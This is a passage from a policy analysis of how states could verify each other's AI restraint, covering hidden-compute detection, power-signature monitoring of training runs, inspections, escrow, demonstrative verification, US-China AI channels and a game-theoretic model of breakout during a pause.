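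B would be less likely to find a site if A was trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that B could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They also say that this is one of the least studied parts of the problem, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that public researchers don't know about.

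Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100 chips and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, the electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 per cent.

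Parshall estimates that, in many scenarios, checking the remaining suspicious sites in the United States would take about as many inspections as the country's workplace safety agency already carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. To do any of this, B would need data from A's electricity companies and permission to send inspectors, and a government is unlikely to grant either to a rival threatening to bomb it.

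Other sources may help B choose where to look. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest infrared images, social media posts and the records of companies that supply specialised parts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add spies, whistleblowers and unintentional leaks.

The most optimistic estimate assumes that the two governments cooperate. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow down AI. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that the scenario itself words this differently, with each side confident after a year of declarations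 and inspections that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

Even a small hidden share of a country's compute could matter. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. DeepSeek showed that a developer can train a strong model with far fewer.

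### Is the site running, and is it training?

Ordinary satellite images are much better for tracking a data centre's construction than its operation. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the outside changes little once the building is finished, and that cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. Thermal images could reveal more. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 thermal imaging satellite on 30 March 2026. Its sensor can distinguish details about 3.5 metres across, which is probably enough to pick out heat from individual buildings and cooling equipment.

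If B sees that a data centre is hot, the heat could have several explanations. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically run at an average of 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. If A stopped training and used the same chips for inference, the site might stay nearly as hot.

Training and inference use power differently. During training, large numbers of chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference serves many separate requests that start and finish at different times, so its power use has no steady rhythm. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres which found that training's synchronised peaks left about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

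In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. A real training run speeds up and slows down slightly, so they used a sonar method for following a tone as its pitch drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

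A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so that false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that only did inference. An inspector would have to combine many readings. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day's readings, they cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they had tested. All these results come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power use. Other work with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

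Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured real hardware, but only one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cable and made 930 five-second recordings. From these, their program distinguished training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights, which doesn't happen during inference.

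A chip's built-in sensors can provide similar information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested this on 93 training tasks, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference tasks and 19 unrelated ones. Kimpson and colleagues quote an accuracy of 98.2 per cent for the method overall, but 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised tasks. The greater weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the sensors and could report false readings.

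All three methods need equipment inside A's facilities or data from them. A satellite can't replace them, because heat leaves a large building far too slowly to reveal a cycle that lasts about a second. Without A's cooperation or an agent on the site, B probably couldn't tell whether A had switched from training to inference.

Even a good meter may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being a reliable guide as developers gain more from inference and from adapting finished models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference. An inspector could therefore see mostly inference at a site that was making A's best model more capable.

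### Who is using it?

Unlike a bomber base, an AI data centre may have one owner, another operator and several tenants. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave it unclear who uses the chips and how much, because rental deals are often secret. A site's location doesn't reliably show which country's companies operate it, either. Weijers, Veld and Baker compiled data on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value.

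Purchase contracts sometimes name the chips' user. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth about $1.7 million. It concluded that the buyers' academic status helped obscure ties to intelligence and military bodies. Fifty-six chips are a tiny part of China's stock, so the contracts are more useful for finding military connections than for measuring capacity.

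### Why compute is an imperfect guide to capability

B most wants to know A's capability state, meaning what A's best models can do at a given time, including those A hasn't released. Compute is only indirect evidence of this. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute".

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. Parshall uses a current rate of about a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, A could do with 100,000 chips next year what would take 300,000 with this year's methods, and its data centres would look the same. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, which is equivalent to less than four months of algorithmic progress. B would therefore gain fairly little from better satellite pictures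 unless it also knew how good A's algorithms were.

A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute longer before it answers, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. If B tests A's public model at its ordinary settings, B may underestimate what A can do with the same model and far more chips. A large chip stock matters a great deal here because it determines how many copies A can run at once and how long each can work on a problem.

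Unreleased models are the largest gap in what B can see. Developers test models before releasing them, so their in-house models are often stronger than anything B can buy. B can't assume that this lead stays constant, since A could delay a release for safety, business or military reasons. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said Americans should always assume China's "best is behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. A cautious government might adopt the same rule about any rival, but it then couldn't recognise a rival that really had stopped.

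#### The DeepSeek-R1 surprise

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent in a day, as investors wondered whether AI needed as many chips as they had thought. In Washington, the release cast doubt on assumptions behind chip policy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) listed several, including that export controls would widen the American lead in AI hardware and keep Chinese competition inside China.

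A ranking of developers by compute would have put DeepSeek well down the list. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute, against about 15 per cent for Google and 5 to 10 per cent for OpenAI. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. These would draw about 3.3 MW at the power use Parshall assumes for similar chips. A building housing only those chips would have been well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work reliably.

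DeepSeek may also have gained some of R1's ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek "highly likely" used OpenAI's models in this way without permission. The institute campaigns for a tougher policy towards China, and the committee was investigating a Chinese competitor, so neither is a neutral source. If they are right, part of R1's ability came from computation in American data centres, which a count of DeepSeek's chips would not include.

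However, DeepSeek had publicly previewed R1 in November 2024 and had published V3, with a detailed technical paper, that December. Specialists had noticed, but many investors and officials had not. The surprise came partly from people paying too little attention to public evidence, and it ended because DeepSeek published its model, which a government with something to hide would not have done.

Compute still matters, because a richer developer can adopt an efficient method once it is public and apply it with many more chips. But a small, visible stock of compute doesn't prove to B that a developer is far behind.

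### Readiness for military or cyber use

Before armed forces can use a strong model as a weapon, they have to connect it to their own systems, test it and train people to work with it. Some of this shows up in budgets and contracts, but these can make a country look more or less ready than it is. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes how Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026 without a matching increase in funding. A rival that read only the strategy might think American forces were readier than they were. A cyberattack, by contrast, might need little more than a capable model, some chips and a small team, so preparations for it could leave no trace in procurement records.

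B would therefore depend heavily on spies to judge both capability and readiness. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also fill it with disinformation and noise, so human sources will become more important. Electronic spying may also reach some models. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that intruders could steal or monitor closely guarded models even at the best American data centres.

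A stolen copy of one of A's models would let B test it directly, which satellites can't do, but B still wouldn't know whether A had a better one. A spy might know, but B would have to decide whether to trust them. Moscow received false reports about American biological weapons from such a source, Dmitri Polyakov.

### The alert-level counterparts

During the Cold War, much of the activity a rival needed to observe to judge the readiness of nuclear forces took place outdoors. AI programmes resemble those forces most in their buildings and equipment, and much less in what the forces did when their alert level changed.

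| AI programme | Closest nuclear counterpart | Where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres and power supply | Bomber and missile bases | Data centres also do ordinary civilian work |
| Chip stocks | Stocks of weapons, especially small tactical warheads | Companies buy and sell chips, and a new model can make the same chips more useful |
| A site that is running | Routine activity at a base | Data centres run day and night in peacetime, so heat is no sign of a crisis |
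| Training or inference | Training flights or preparation for war | Satellites could watch bombers, but telling these two apart takes a meter on the site |
| The user | The command that controls the weapons | Several companies and agencies may share one building |
| The best model's abilities | The performance of a weapon | Nuclear tests shook seismometers abroad; a developer can test a model indoors |
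| Readiness for use | A loaded bomber with its crew aboard | Nothing visible corresponds to it |

Strategic Air Command's plan for DEFCON 1 had bomber crews waiting in their aircraft. A model that country A has prepared for a cyberattack can run on the same chips, in the same building and at the same temperature as one answering customers' questions, so a rival may not be able to use these signs to tell them apart.

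Some nuclear preparations were also hidden, such as the launch keys that Bruce Blair and his fellow officer laid on their console in 1973. But Moscow could still see signs of the alert, because the same order put crews to work on bombers in the open. By contrast, a government could ready its AI for an attack, or make it less ready, without moving anything that a satellite could photograph.

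## Which acts of AI restraint could a rival believe?

If A wants B to notice its restraint, it has to choose an act partly for how the act looks to B. The table roughly compares eight acts by whether B can see the act, what A gives up if its restraint is real, what A gives up if it is only pretending, how quickly A can undo the act, and what else B might take it for.

| Act | Can B see it? | Cost to a restrained A | Cost to a deceiver | Time to undo | Likely misreading |
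| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing a declared training run | Only with a meter or inspectors | A late product | Almost nothing if the run continues elsewhere | Hours | Technical trouble |
| Switching off a site | Yes, from the lack of heat | Idle chips, lost customers | Idle chips, but little delay if it has another site | Hours, or weeks if A removes equipment | Maintenance, or a move to another site |
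| Moving chips from training to customers | Partly, from prices and service | Small; it may even earn money | A slower project | Hours | Ordinary business |
| Delaying a release | Yes | Lost sales | Lost sales, but it can still use the model | Minutes | Keeping a weapon secret |
| Admitting inspectors | Yes | Exposed secrets | Exposed secrets and a risk of discovery | At once, but B would notice | A staged tour |
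| Placing assets in escrow | Yes | The deposit, if B attacks anyway | The deposit, if it exploits B | Depends on who holds it | A sign that A expects to dominate |
| Writing sovereignty into model specifications | The text, but not the behaviour | Very little | Very little | Days | Propaganda |
| Hardware that limits use | Only by examining the chips | Years of development, less useful chips | Its whole plan, if it has no other chips | Slow, if the locks hold | A lock to which A has kept the key |

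### Pauses, customers and delayed releases

A pause comes too late if A has already finished the dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if A deleted every copy, it might have no way to prove this to B. A pause is therefore most believable early in a training run, when the saved weights are still of little use.

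If A moved chips from training to serving customers, B could partly check this by becoming a customer. Lower prices, faster answers or looser usage limits would suggest that A was running more inference for the public. But better software could have the same effects, and A might have moved the chips anyway because it was profitable. The move also wouldn't rule out progress in A's AI capabilities, since reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference.

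Delaying a release could backfire, because B can test a model that it can buy but fears a finished model that A keeps to itself. Releasing the model on time may reassure B more than holding it back, though it could also give hackers in B a better tool.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

B could interpret a pause more easily if it already knew what A had planned to run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. A run above the threshold would be a breach unless the country had declared it and allowed monitoring. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A jointly governed secretariat would compare some of these records with chip inventories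 and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested cheating. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

This agreement doesn't require anyone to stop anything, so it is easier to accept than a limit on AI capabilities. But it would give B a baseline, as the DEFCON scale gave Dobrynin in 1973. If A declares a 100-day run starting on 1 April and halts it on 10 May, B knows that the run was about 40 per cent complete and can watch for signs that the rest is continuing elsewhere.

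Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected this would give away part of its advantage by agreeing to the bargain. That is discouraging for A and B, since B fears that A's lead will be decisive. But a leader that fears a preventive attack also has a reason to give warning, because secrecy might provoke the attack.

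The harder problem may be agreeing on how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was prepared to accept, not the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

Daley expects a similar dispute over AI and thinks it could be self-reinforcing. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips A has, how A connects them and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how quickly A could mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are, so A would restrict what it shared. B would then be less certain, its hawks would demand more access, and A would have more to fear from spying. Better AI could make this worse by helping B extract more secrets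 from the same records, including old ones it had stored.

His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the other side collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. The threshold would also need frequent revision, because better algorithms let a developer do more below it. B also has to learn of a breach during the training run, because finding out after A has trained and copied the model would give B no warning.

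### How a state could show that a site is off

A could also offer evidence without any agreement. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) introduced the idea of demonstrative verification, which Bidgood and Revill applied to the American renunciation of biological weapons. Patton and Podvig want a state's own evidence to be strong enough to survive a hostile rival's challenge. The state makes a precise promise, publishes a formal procedure for checking it and relies on tools that outsiders can also use, such as commercial satellites. Because the state runs the procedure, it can arrange for the satellites to get a good view.

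Their most detailed example is a country with 300 missile silos that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It wants to prove this without revealing which silos are empty, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It publishes the locations of all 300 silos and privately lists 200 empty ones.
2. It runs each entry on the private list through a hash function, which turns text into a code that outsiders can't reverse, and publishes the 200 codes. If it later changed an entry, the code would no longer match.
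3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two of the codes. This could be the EuroMillions lottery or a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings and Santiago's public transport.
4. The country reveals the two silos behind those codes, which helps to expose any silo it has listed twice. A further random choice picks one of the two.
5. A day later it opens that silo, and commercial satellites photograph the inside.

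Removing a missile and its warheads takes many hours, so the country couldn't empty a loaded silo in time without a serious risk of exposure. If it secretly kept 150 missiles and listed 50 loaded silos as empty, it would have a one-in-four chance of having to open a loaded silo at each demonstration. It could instead empty the extra silos before every demonstration and refill them afterwards, but that would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

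A data centre is harder to demonstrate in this way, because A could switch off the chips within minutes of the draw. A could address this by disabling equipment that is large and slow to replace. Google's building in Omaha has 14 large cooling fans for about 210 MW of heat, so a one-gigawatt campus with the same equipment would have about 67. A could lift the fans off with cranes and lay them in rows beside the towers, where a rival could count them in commercial satellite images. If a crew could refit five a day, A would need about two weeks to restore full cooling, far longer than the 17 hours it took to get Ed MacNeil's bomber ready for war in 1973. More crews would shorten the wait but be easier to see.

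Patton and Podvig suggest something similar for stored nuclear weapons. A state would place barriers outside the storage site, along with metal reflectors that show up clearly on satellite radar, so that outsiders could tell if anyone moved them.

Hash codes would be more useful for a campus that was still partly running. A could publish a code for each hour's power records, let a random draw choose some of the hours, and then release those records in full. The codes would prove that A hadn't altered the records after publishing the codes, but not that the records were accurate. B would still want to compare them with thermal images from the same hours, or to have its own meter on the site.

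None of this provides information about sites A hasn't declared. Missile silos suit the method because they are fixed, distinctive and fairly easy to count.

### What would a 60-day shutdown prove?

Suppose A switches off a one-gigawatt campus for 60 days. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle is about this size and holds 818,000 H100-equivalents. The restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities cost about $30,000 each, and at that price A's chips would be worth about $25 billion. This is a rough estimate, because large American buyers probably pay a quite different price. The other figures are assumptions: $15 billion for buildings, power supply and networking, and a working life of five years for the chips and 15 years for everything else.

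cost of standing idle = purchase price × 60 days ÷ working life in days

chips: $25 billion × 60 ÷ 1,825 = $0.82 billion

everything else: $15 billion × 60 ÷ 5,475 = $0.16 billion

The total is about $1 billion. A would save some electricity, but less than $90 million worth at $60 per megawatt-hour. If newer chips made the old ones obsolete after three years instead of five, the total would rise to about $1.5 billion. It would be higher still if customers left and didn't come back.

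The idle chips are a sunk cost, which a deceiver would willingly accept to avoid a war and keep its plan going. The lost time is more informative, because a deceiver wants the model urgently. How much time the deceiver loses depends on what other chips it has. The table assumes that the interrupted run needed the whole campus and that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

| Other compute A could use | Days of work recovered during the 60 | Delay to the run |
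| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 60 days |
| Hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Less than 1 | 59 days |
| Hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 | 53 days |
| Another known campus, half the size | 30 | 30 days |
| Another known campus, the same size | 60 | None |

For a run this large, even the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a rival couldn't rule out would recover only about a week. B should worry more about the campuses it already knows about. A country with most of the 15.1 gigawatts that Epoch AI tracks could move the run to another campus and make its customers wait. A hidden site would matter more if the run were nearly finished, or if A needed only a few thousand chips, as DeepSeek did for V3.

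Suppose B roughly estimates that a restrained A would shut the campus nine times in ten, and that a deceiver would do the same if it had somewhere else to train. Without a second site, a deceiver would shut the campus only one time in ten. If B is sure that A will gain a decisive advantage and thinks A is equally likely to be restrained or hostile, B needs a signal that a restrained A is at least four times as likely to send as a hostile one. The shutdown meets that standard only if B thinks there is at most a 16 per cent chance that a deceiver has a usable second site. If B thinks A has only an even chance of gaining that advantage, the limit rises to about 62 per cent.

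So a deceiver with a suitable second campus would probably pay for the shutdown, and B would know this. To make the signal stronger, A would have to switch off every campus that could take over the run, or prove that those left running were busy with customers. Switching off all 15.1 gigawatts would cost about $15 billion on the same assumptions and deprive many people of AI services. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a secret project could catch up sooner if compute kept growing, so even a complete shutdown would then reassure B less over time.

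### Letting inspectors in

Inspectors could settle some of these doubts. B would choose them, so it wouldn't have to rely on A's photographs, and they could install meters that distinguish training from inference. A could expel the inspectors at any time, but B would know at once, whereas most other ways of undoing restraint would give B no such warning.

The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, which affects an honest A too. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe comparing missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose trade secrets. A data centre is big and fixed like a silo, but like a fermenter it can have several uses, since the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

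Inspectors would learn much less if the chips were off. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power down or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A would lose all the income from those chips, but the inspectors would see mainly how many there were and how A had arranged them. Inspection would therefore work well with the 60-day shutdown. Inspection would be harder at military sites, which governments may refuse to open regardless of what is inside.

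A rival may also turn down the invitation or dismiss the visit as staged. Patton and Podvig give the more encouraging example of France, which dismantled the plants that made nuclear material for its weapons and invited observers to watch. They consider this sufficient evidence that the plants were gone. But France destroyed large, specialised machinery, whereas an idle data centre can be restarted.

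### Escrow and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's main practical proposal for reducible costs is escrow, in which an independent third party holds A's deposit. If A got its deposit back on a fixed date, a deceiver could attack the day after, so Patell and Guest suggest returning it a set time after A reaches an agreed level of AI capability. That would at least give B some years to catch up or negotiate.

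Their more promising idea is to deposit computing power. A would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet for training and inference. A would never need them back, so the deposit could last indefinitely. If A exploited B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. American companies already operate many data centres abroad, so this would not be unusual. But many hosts are American allies, and B might doubt that an ally would ever seize the chips. A might fear that a host B trusted more would seize them without cause.

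The deposit may also be too small. In the earlier example, a hostile A gained five times as much from exploiting B as it would lose in a war. If a war would cost A $1 trillion, the deposit would have to exceed $5 trillion. At $40 billion a gigawatt, all the capacity that Epoch AI tracks would be worth about $600 billion. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as A's economy grows, or including things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

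Chips may be worth more as a deposit than their purchase price. If A needed most of its chips to exploit B, losing the ones abroad would both punish A and weaken its attack. B would care more about what A could still do without those chips than about their price.

A might also try to take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the deposit as soon as it sees A attack, so that A would have to strike B and the host at the same moment. This would be harder than attacking B alone, but perhaps not much harder for a country with a decisive advantage.

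Patell and Guest also consider penalties that need no host. For instance, detectors that registered an American first strike could automatically cut the power to important military data centres. The two see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported serious cheating, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic power cut would be much riskier than automatic sanctions, because a false alarm could disable A's forces and B would have a strong incentive to cause one.

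### Rules for models, officials and chips

A model specification is a developer's written description of how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a principle of respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already endorsed in the UN Charter. B could read the published text but couldn't tell whether the defence ministry was using a different version. Anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop such a principle, and users have often got models to do things their developers had forbidden.

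A government could make the change harder to hide by requiring an audit whenever someone removed the principle and by limiting who could use the altered model. More officials and engineers would then know about the change, and one of them might talk. The benefit is modest, but these steps take so little effort that they may still be worthwhile.

Laws about who can order an attack may be more convincing, because a legislature has to change them in public. American presidents normally have to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances they can limit the report to eight senior members. Patell and Guest propose narrowing such exceptions. They also show how easily a law could fail to cover an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress, for example,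 defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week.

Appointing officials known for restraint would also send a signal, but foreign governments may know little about the officials' records, and the next president could replace them.

Hardware limits would bind whoever was in office. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices on AI chips that could stop developers from giving models certain dangerous capabilities. The technology may need several more years of work, so it couldn't help in a crisis today. B would also have to know how many older chips lacked the device. And a model that couldn't plan a cyberattack might still do general research that led to a new weapon.

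The same approach could apply to weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields. Such a weapon would have to detect an attack reliably, even though A might want to fake one and B might want to hide one. Keeping a weapon inside a fixed area is easier, because it only has to track its own location.

### Could states agree on an AI readiness scale?

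Moscow had no part in drawing up the DEFCON scale, but states could agree on an AI scale together. It might look like this:

| Level | What the government would announce | What a rival could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Normal work; no new large training run | Whether declared sites look normal |
| 4 | A large run will start on a stated date | Site and power use, with meters |
| 3 | The armed forces have reserved commercial chips | Contracts, and worse service for customers |
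| 2 | Military units have connected new models to their networks | Very little |
| 1 | Units have permission to use them in an attack | Almost nothing |

B would be least able to verify A's level at levels 2 and 1, when it would most want to know it. A could announce a return from level 2 to level 4 without disconnecting anything. A could also raise its readiness without announcing a change, as Nixon did with nuclear forces in 1969.

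More limited notifications look feasible. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Four participants discuss the options in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). Colin Kahl suggests that the two countries notify each other of military exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. He also proposes a common list of types of AI failure and standard procedures for contacting the other side when an AI-enabled system does something unintended. Sun Chenghao also suggests advance notice of deployments and reports after operations.

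These measures might work because they cover equipment that is partly visible. But Kahl points out that outsiders struggle to tell a drone or satellite with AI from one without it, let alone military software from civilian software. Notifications would help B recognise an ordinary exercise, but they would give it little assurance about software that A kept secret.

### Official US–China channels in late 2026

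The United States and China have begun to build a channel that could carry such messages. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026) says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue.

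They went further during Xi's visit to the United States that September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported both steps and a next round of talks in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. They describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and don't mention declaring training runs, inspecting sites or limiting compute.

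On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two sides still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

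The governments set up the channel to report accidents, but they could also use it to explain a deliberate act of restraint, as Kennedy's private message did in November 1962. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to explain such steps privately before announcing them, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss them as propaganda. If A planned to switch off a campus, it could tell B through the channel which buildings would go cold, on what date and for how long, and B could then check.

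B would also need to be sure the message came from A's government. Kahl recommends that the two countries agree on ways to authenticate text and voices on their official lines, because AI can now imitate both.

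## How long does a visible pause reassure?

Suppose A declares a 100-day training run, halts it after 40 days and keeps it halted for a year. B's inspectors confirm the halt every week. Meanwhile A keeps buying chips, doubling its stock every six months, and ends the year with four times as many. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, A could then finish the remaining 60 days of work in 15. The halt looks the same to B on the last day as on the first, but B would now have a quarter of the time to react to a restart.

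When a state secretly restarts AI development during a pause (a breakout), its rival's response window is the time it has to act between discovering the breakout and the breakout becoming decisive. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how this window shrinks during a 36-month pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan measures the window from the start of the breakout rather than from its discovery, so any delay in discovering it leaves less time to act.

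### How a follower catches up

In the model, A leads and B is six months behind. Both pause, then B secretly restarts while A keeps its promise. Compute grows throughout:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt)

K₀ is the compute at the start, t is the number of months since then, and g is the monthly growth rate. Gan chooses g so that compute doubles every six months. For a country doing research,

pace of research = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

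F is the capability of its best model, from 0 for AI that automates machine-learning engineering to 1 for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. φ(F) measures how much a model of that capability speeds up further research, and x is the share of compute that goes to research. ε is set at one half, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the pace, and research capacity doubles once a year.

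B also learns from A. Once it breaks out, its capability, F_B, grows at the rate

a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is B's own research, where a is its starting speed with a model at level 0 and γ, half of g, is the growth rate of research capacity. The second part is diffusion, which is what B picks up from A's models and methods. F is now A's capability, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

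If B's own research ran at a constant speed, a, and the gap at the start were G, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

In an invented example, the gap is 100 points, B's own research gains 4 points a month, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each month. B gains about 14 points in the first month but needs 12.5 months to catch up, rather than the seven that pace implies, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. After a year's pause the gap is still 100 points, but B's own research now gains 8 points a month, so catching up takes 8.1 months. After a two-year pause it takes 4.9 months.

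Gan's full model, in which B's research keeps speeding up during the chase, gives 12 months at the start, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

### What monitoring has to achieve

B will break out of the pause only if it expects to gain. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. A country that discovers a breakout in time therefore does better to restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater in a race with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5.

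Monitors find a breakout at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they miss it for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

where C is the payoff from cooperation, T the payoff from a successful breakout and R the payoff from a race. Each country also pays ηm for the monitoring, where η is the cost per unit, set at 27. It will accept that bill only if it is no larger than C − R, its gain from avoiding a race. Putting the two conditions together gives

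ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

With Gan's numbers, the level of monitoring, m, must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, where w is the window in months, and at most 0.0556. The two limits meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the burden of enough monitoring to deter a breakout outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

| Months into the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Average wait for a finding (months) | Would both sides pay? |
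| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 15 | No |

Voluntary cooperation is possible until month 18.9, when B's catch-up time falls to the critical window. If A would need a month to restart after an alarm, cooperation is possible only until month 14.8. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation through month 31.8, by which time B could no longer catch up before A's scheduled restart. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

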